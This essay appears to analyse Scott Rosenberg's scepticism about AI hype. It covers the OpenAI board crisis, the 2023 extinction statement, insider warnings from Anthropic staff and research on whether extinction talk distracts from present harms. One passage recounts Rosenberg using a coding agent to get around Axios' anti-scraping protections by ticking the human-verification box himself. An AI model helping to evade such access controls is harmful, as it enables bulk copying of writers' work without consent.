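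The two explanations may fit together if the directors acted on Altman's dishonesty but were less willing to tolerate it because they feared AI. Directors of an ordinary software firm might have put up with an evasive chief executive, as Gruber's reaction suggests. OpenAI's directors believed they were overseeing a technology that could become dangerous, which they could not do without reliable information from Altman. McCauley testified that their doubts about oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Republic World.

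Rosenberg was right that the board had split and that Sutskever had a large part in turning it against Altman. He also had good reason to describe a long-running tension between research and business. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk's side, said she had watched the company focus less on research and more on commercial products. But his claim that this tension was the root of the firing has not held up. None of the directors who voted to remove Altman has testified that they did it because he was moving too fast.

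Rosenberg's caution about the unknown facts was sincere and turned out to be necessary, but he did not apply it throughout the article. The headline described a culture clash "behind" the firing, and the first sentence stated without qualification that the drama reflected a deep rift. When Axios cited him two days later, it gave the rift as the board's reason for firing Altman and left out his warning that the full story was still unknown.

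## The extinction statement and Rosenberg's own scepticism

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about AI and human extinction, signed by several hundred researchers and executives. In February 2024 an Axios column quoted the statement and, a few paragraphs later, reported a remark by Rosenberg about the motives of people who make large claims for AI. In July 2026, after he had left Axios, he wrote on his blog that he also doubted their timetables.

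### The sentence and its signatories

In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". They did not ask for a pause, a regulator or a law. According to the preamble, the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, and they wanted people who took the most severe risks seriously to see how many others did too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

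Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did the cryptographer Martin Hellman, professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact to avoid the false names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

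Critics replied the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker added that it distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. People often make these two complaints together, but the signatories' motives are a separate question from the statement's effects.

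*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, avoided the question of motive. It granted that recent progress might have raised the chance of an AI wiping out humanity. But it argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier, so other risks were as important and more urgent. This objection is harder to answer than Baker's, though it leads to a disagreement about which risks to address first among people who all consider powerful AI dangerous. PopSci reported that Hendrycks thought ignoring present harms was as reckless as focusing only on them.

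No known article by Rosenberg from May or June 2023 is about the statement, but that is not evidence of his opinion of it.

### One bullet in February 2024

On 27 February 2024, Axios founders Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen devoted their column, *Behind the Curtain*, to "AI's doom or boom". Most of it was warnings from people who build AI. Amodei gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance that the technology could destroy humanity, and Hinton feared that it could do so within our lifetimes. The columnists quoted the extinction statement in full and called it "chilling". They contrasted it with Marc Andreessen's promise of a techno-utopia, then observed that both sides regard AI as "unimaginably gigantically powerful".

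The columnists make three short comments on that shared belief and attribute only the second to Rosenberg. The first is their own verdict, "Probably true!" The second is that this is "a self-serving view that puts their work at the center of the universe". The column has no quotation marks around these words, so the idea is his but the wording may be theirs. The third is that technology products have historically been overhyped and then turned out "big, but not as huge as sold". That sounds like Rosenberg, who wrote a book about a late software project, and it may have come from the same conversation, but the columnists don't attribute it to him.

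Baker's complaint was against the people who warned of extinction, but Rosenberg's remark applies equally to Andreessen, who expected AI to save everyone. It also fits Rosenberg's longer-standing interest in whose side a technology company is on.

The remark had little effect on the rest of the column. VandeHei and Allen ended with Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering at OpenAI, who said he didn't know whether the doomers were right and described his company's policy of releasing products in careful stages. Narayanan may well have been sincere, but he is the kind of source whose interests Rosenberg had just told readers to bear in mind.

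### What a motive can show

A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence but does not make it false. To take invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't become enormously powerful. If an AI executive would predict enormous power nine times in ten when it was coming and eight times in ten when it wasn't, hearing the prediction should raise the reader's estimate from 50 to only 53 per cent. The same prediction should raise it to 75 per cent if it came from someone with nothing to gain, who would make it nine times in ten when it was true and three times in ten when it was false. Neither prediction is a reason to lower the estimate. The remark attributed to Rosenberg is consistent with this, since a view can be both self-serving and "probably true".

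So readers who accept the argument should look to witnesses with less at stake, and some of them signed the extinction statement. Kaljulaid and Hellman weren't selling language models, and a scholar of pandemics gains little if AI becomes the world's chief worry, and might even lose funding. Unfortunately, most of the signatories with the least to gain from AI also know the least about it. Bengio, at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, are better witnesses because they are experts who worked outside the big companies. Rosenberg's wording still applies to them to some extent, because it covers importance as well as money and scholars like their life's work to matter, but if they had wanted only admiration, they could have signed a more optimistic statement.

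Commercial interest doesn't reliably lead AI companies to talk about extinction. Two weeks after the statement, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, called the whole discussion an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). Meta's leaders had the same sort of product to promote and didn't sign. If frightening people were simply good marketing, more AI companies would presumably have done it.

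This is a serious problem for Baker's version of the argument but a much smaller one for Rosenberg's. Gomez had good reason to want customers to think AI was powerful but not lethal. Rosenberg questioned the belief that AI is enormously powerful, and that belief helps companies raise money whether they predict disaster or abundance.

### "What if they're right?"

VandeHei and Allen treated the warnings more sympathetically in their June 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column for Axios. Its title, "What if they're right?", came from a question Amodei had asked them in an interview. They did not mention Rosenberg, who was still managing editor for technology, or his objection.

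They reported that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. They also collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Elon Musk put it at up to 20 per cent, and the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman put it at about 10 per cent. They asked whether readers would get on a plane at those odds.

An airline's accident rate comes from counting flights, but nobody has a comparable count for superintelligent AIs, so the comparison makes the estimates seem more precise than they are. The resignations are better evidence, because people who resign give up a salary, which partly answers the charge of self-interest. Ten resignations are still weaker evidence than ten independent judgements, because colleagues in a small field read the same papers and talk to one another.

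In 2024 Rosenberg had treated the companies' financial interests as a reason to discount what they said. In this column, VandeHei and Allen argued that the companies, to be worth trillions of dollars, needed systems that could outthink the smartest people and work with little supervision, and so would try to build exactly what their own staff feared. Both inferences can be sound, because a company may exaggerate how close it is to such a system while working as hard as it can to build one.

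The self-interest argument faced its strongest challenge in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives sounded more frightened in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported that two of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10 per cent within the next decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

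Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views and aroused suspicion. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Bode (2026) pointed out in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months.

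Coxon's short stay limits what he can have learned there, although he had worked at OpenAI before. That objection doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks. Marketing is a poor explanation of Hubinger's post in particular, because a company about to ask the public for money doesn't obviously benefit when its head of alignment science admits that it has no plan for its most dangerous problem. The three were probably sincere, but that doesn't make them right, and they offered no measurement or experiment for readers to check.

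Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it "reckless not to take them seriously", because the employees giving them have seen models that the public has not. That is the best reply to Rosenberg's remark. Insiders have more to gain from exaggeration than outsiders do, but they also know more, so a reader who discounts them entirely loses the best-informed testimony.

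### A sceptic finds a tool that works

That same week, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory" in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*. Rosenberg had written about the "underwhelming" half in a July blog post, where he said he had "largely" been a sceptic of generative AI since ChatGPT appeared. He complained that the industry was "always two years off" from AGI, self-improving AI or superintelligence, "no matter when you start", and compared this to Musk's habit of promising products far too early.

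He was also reporting a success: he had used AI to copy all his Axios articles to his own computer, which was hard to do by hand because his author page showed only five at a time. He had been asking chatbots to do this since 2023, first ChatGPT and later Claude among others. They improved but kept hitting obstacles, and he would still have had to set up the programming tools and manage the code himself. Then he tried Glaze, a coding agent that specialises in Mac apps. Its first version took 20 minutes and was useless, but Rosenberg described the faults in plain English, Glaze fixed them one by one, and after about an hour he had his archive.

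He was excited by the prospect of ordinary people making their own software, but also uneasy, because he had helped Glaze get around some of Axios' protections against automated copying. He ticked the box that confirms a visitor is human while his program fetched the pages. Anyone could use the same method to take other writers' work in bulk. He expected that sorting out copyright, payment and authorship would take society a great deal of effort. These are harms of existing AI, and the post does not discuss extinction.

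Rosenberg's complaint about timetables has some basis. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated systems, cited Altman as claiming that AGI could arrive in 2025. But Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told interviewers in 2025 that it was "a bit longer" than five years away, so "always two years" is a caricature of the industry as a whole. A missed deadline is also weaker evidence about whether the technology will eventually arrive than about the person who set the deadline, as Rosenberg's own three-year wait for a usable coding tool illustrates.

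Rosenberg wanted to judge AI by "everyday accomplishments" and distrusted benchmarks. The archive is a fair test of that kind, because he set the task himself and kept it the same for three years. But one success at one task can't show how fast AI is improving in general, and it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of a much stronger system.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

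In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on how the public discusses risk, disagreed, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument supports discussing extinction but leaves open whether doing so takes attention away from other problems.

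Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists, tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

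The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of immediate harm.

One exception was in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the rated seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop, and ratings rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. Participants in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than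 existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about competition for scarce attention. Participants could rate both dangers highly, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Five headlines in a survey are also far less exposure than years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction: the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

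Loi and colleagues see the damage in institutions. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object that longtermist calculations always rank extinction above present injustices, and that these calculations guide money and political access. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, directed to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship through which the foundation placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They add that companies can look responsible by studying a distant catastrophe that requires nothing of them now.

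These facts show that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that anyone working on present harms lost either as a result. A donor who funds alignment research might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, and a fellow in a senator's office may have changed very little. To show that extinction warnings distracted from present harms, Loi and colleagues would need to compare budgets or legislative agendas before and after the warnings spread. Their most interesting suggestion is that present harms may themselves lead to catastrophe, since rights violations can weaken democracies until they can't cooperate against any large threat. If so, work on present harms and work on extinction risk overlap more than either camp tends to admit.

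The dispute intensified again after Coxon's resignation. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blind belief in predictions of doom would make people miss real risks such as economic disruption. Bode thought the coverage hid the collapse of American regulators. Futrelle (2026), by contrast, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation.

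Rosenberg's documented position is narrower than any of these. He thought that belief in AI's enormous power flattered the people who held it, and he doubted the dates they predicted. Baker went from alleging self-interest to alleging distraction, but Rosenberg did not allege distraction in either the 2024 remark or the 2026 post. Axios reported the distraction argument in March 2023, but as the opinion of the pause letter's critics. Rosenberg's concern about copied writing shows that he takes a present harm seriously, which is compatible with thinking that extinction deserves attention too. On this evidence he never endorsed the distraction argument, though one of his more than 600 Axios articles may contain it.
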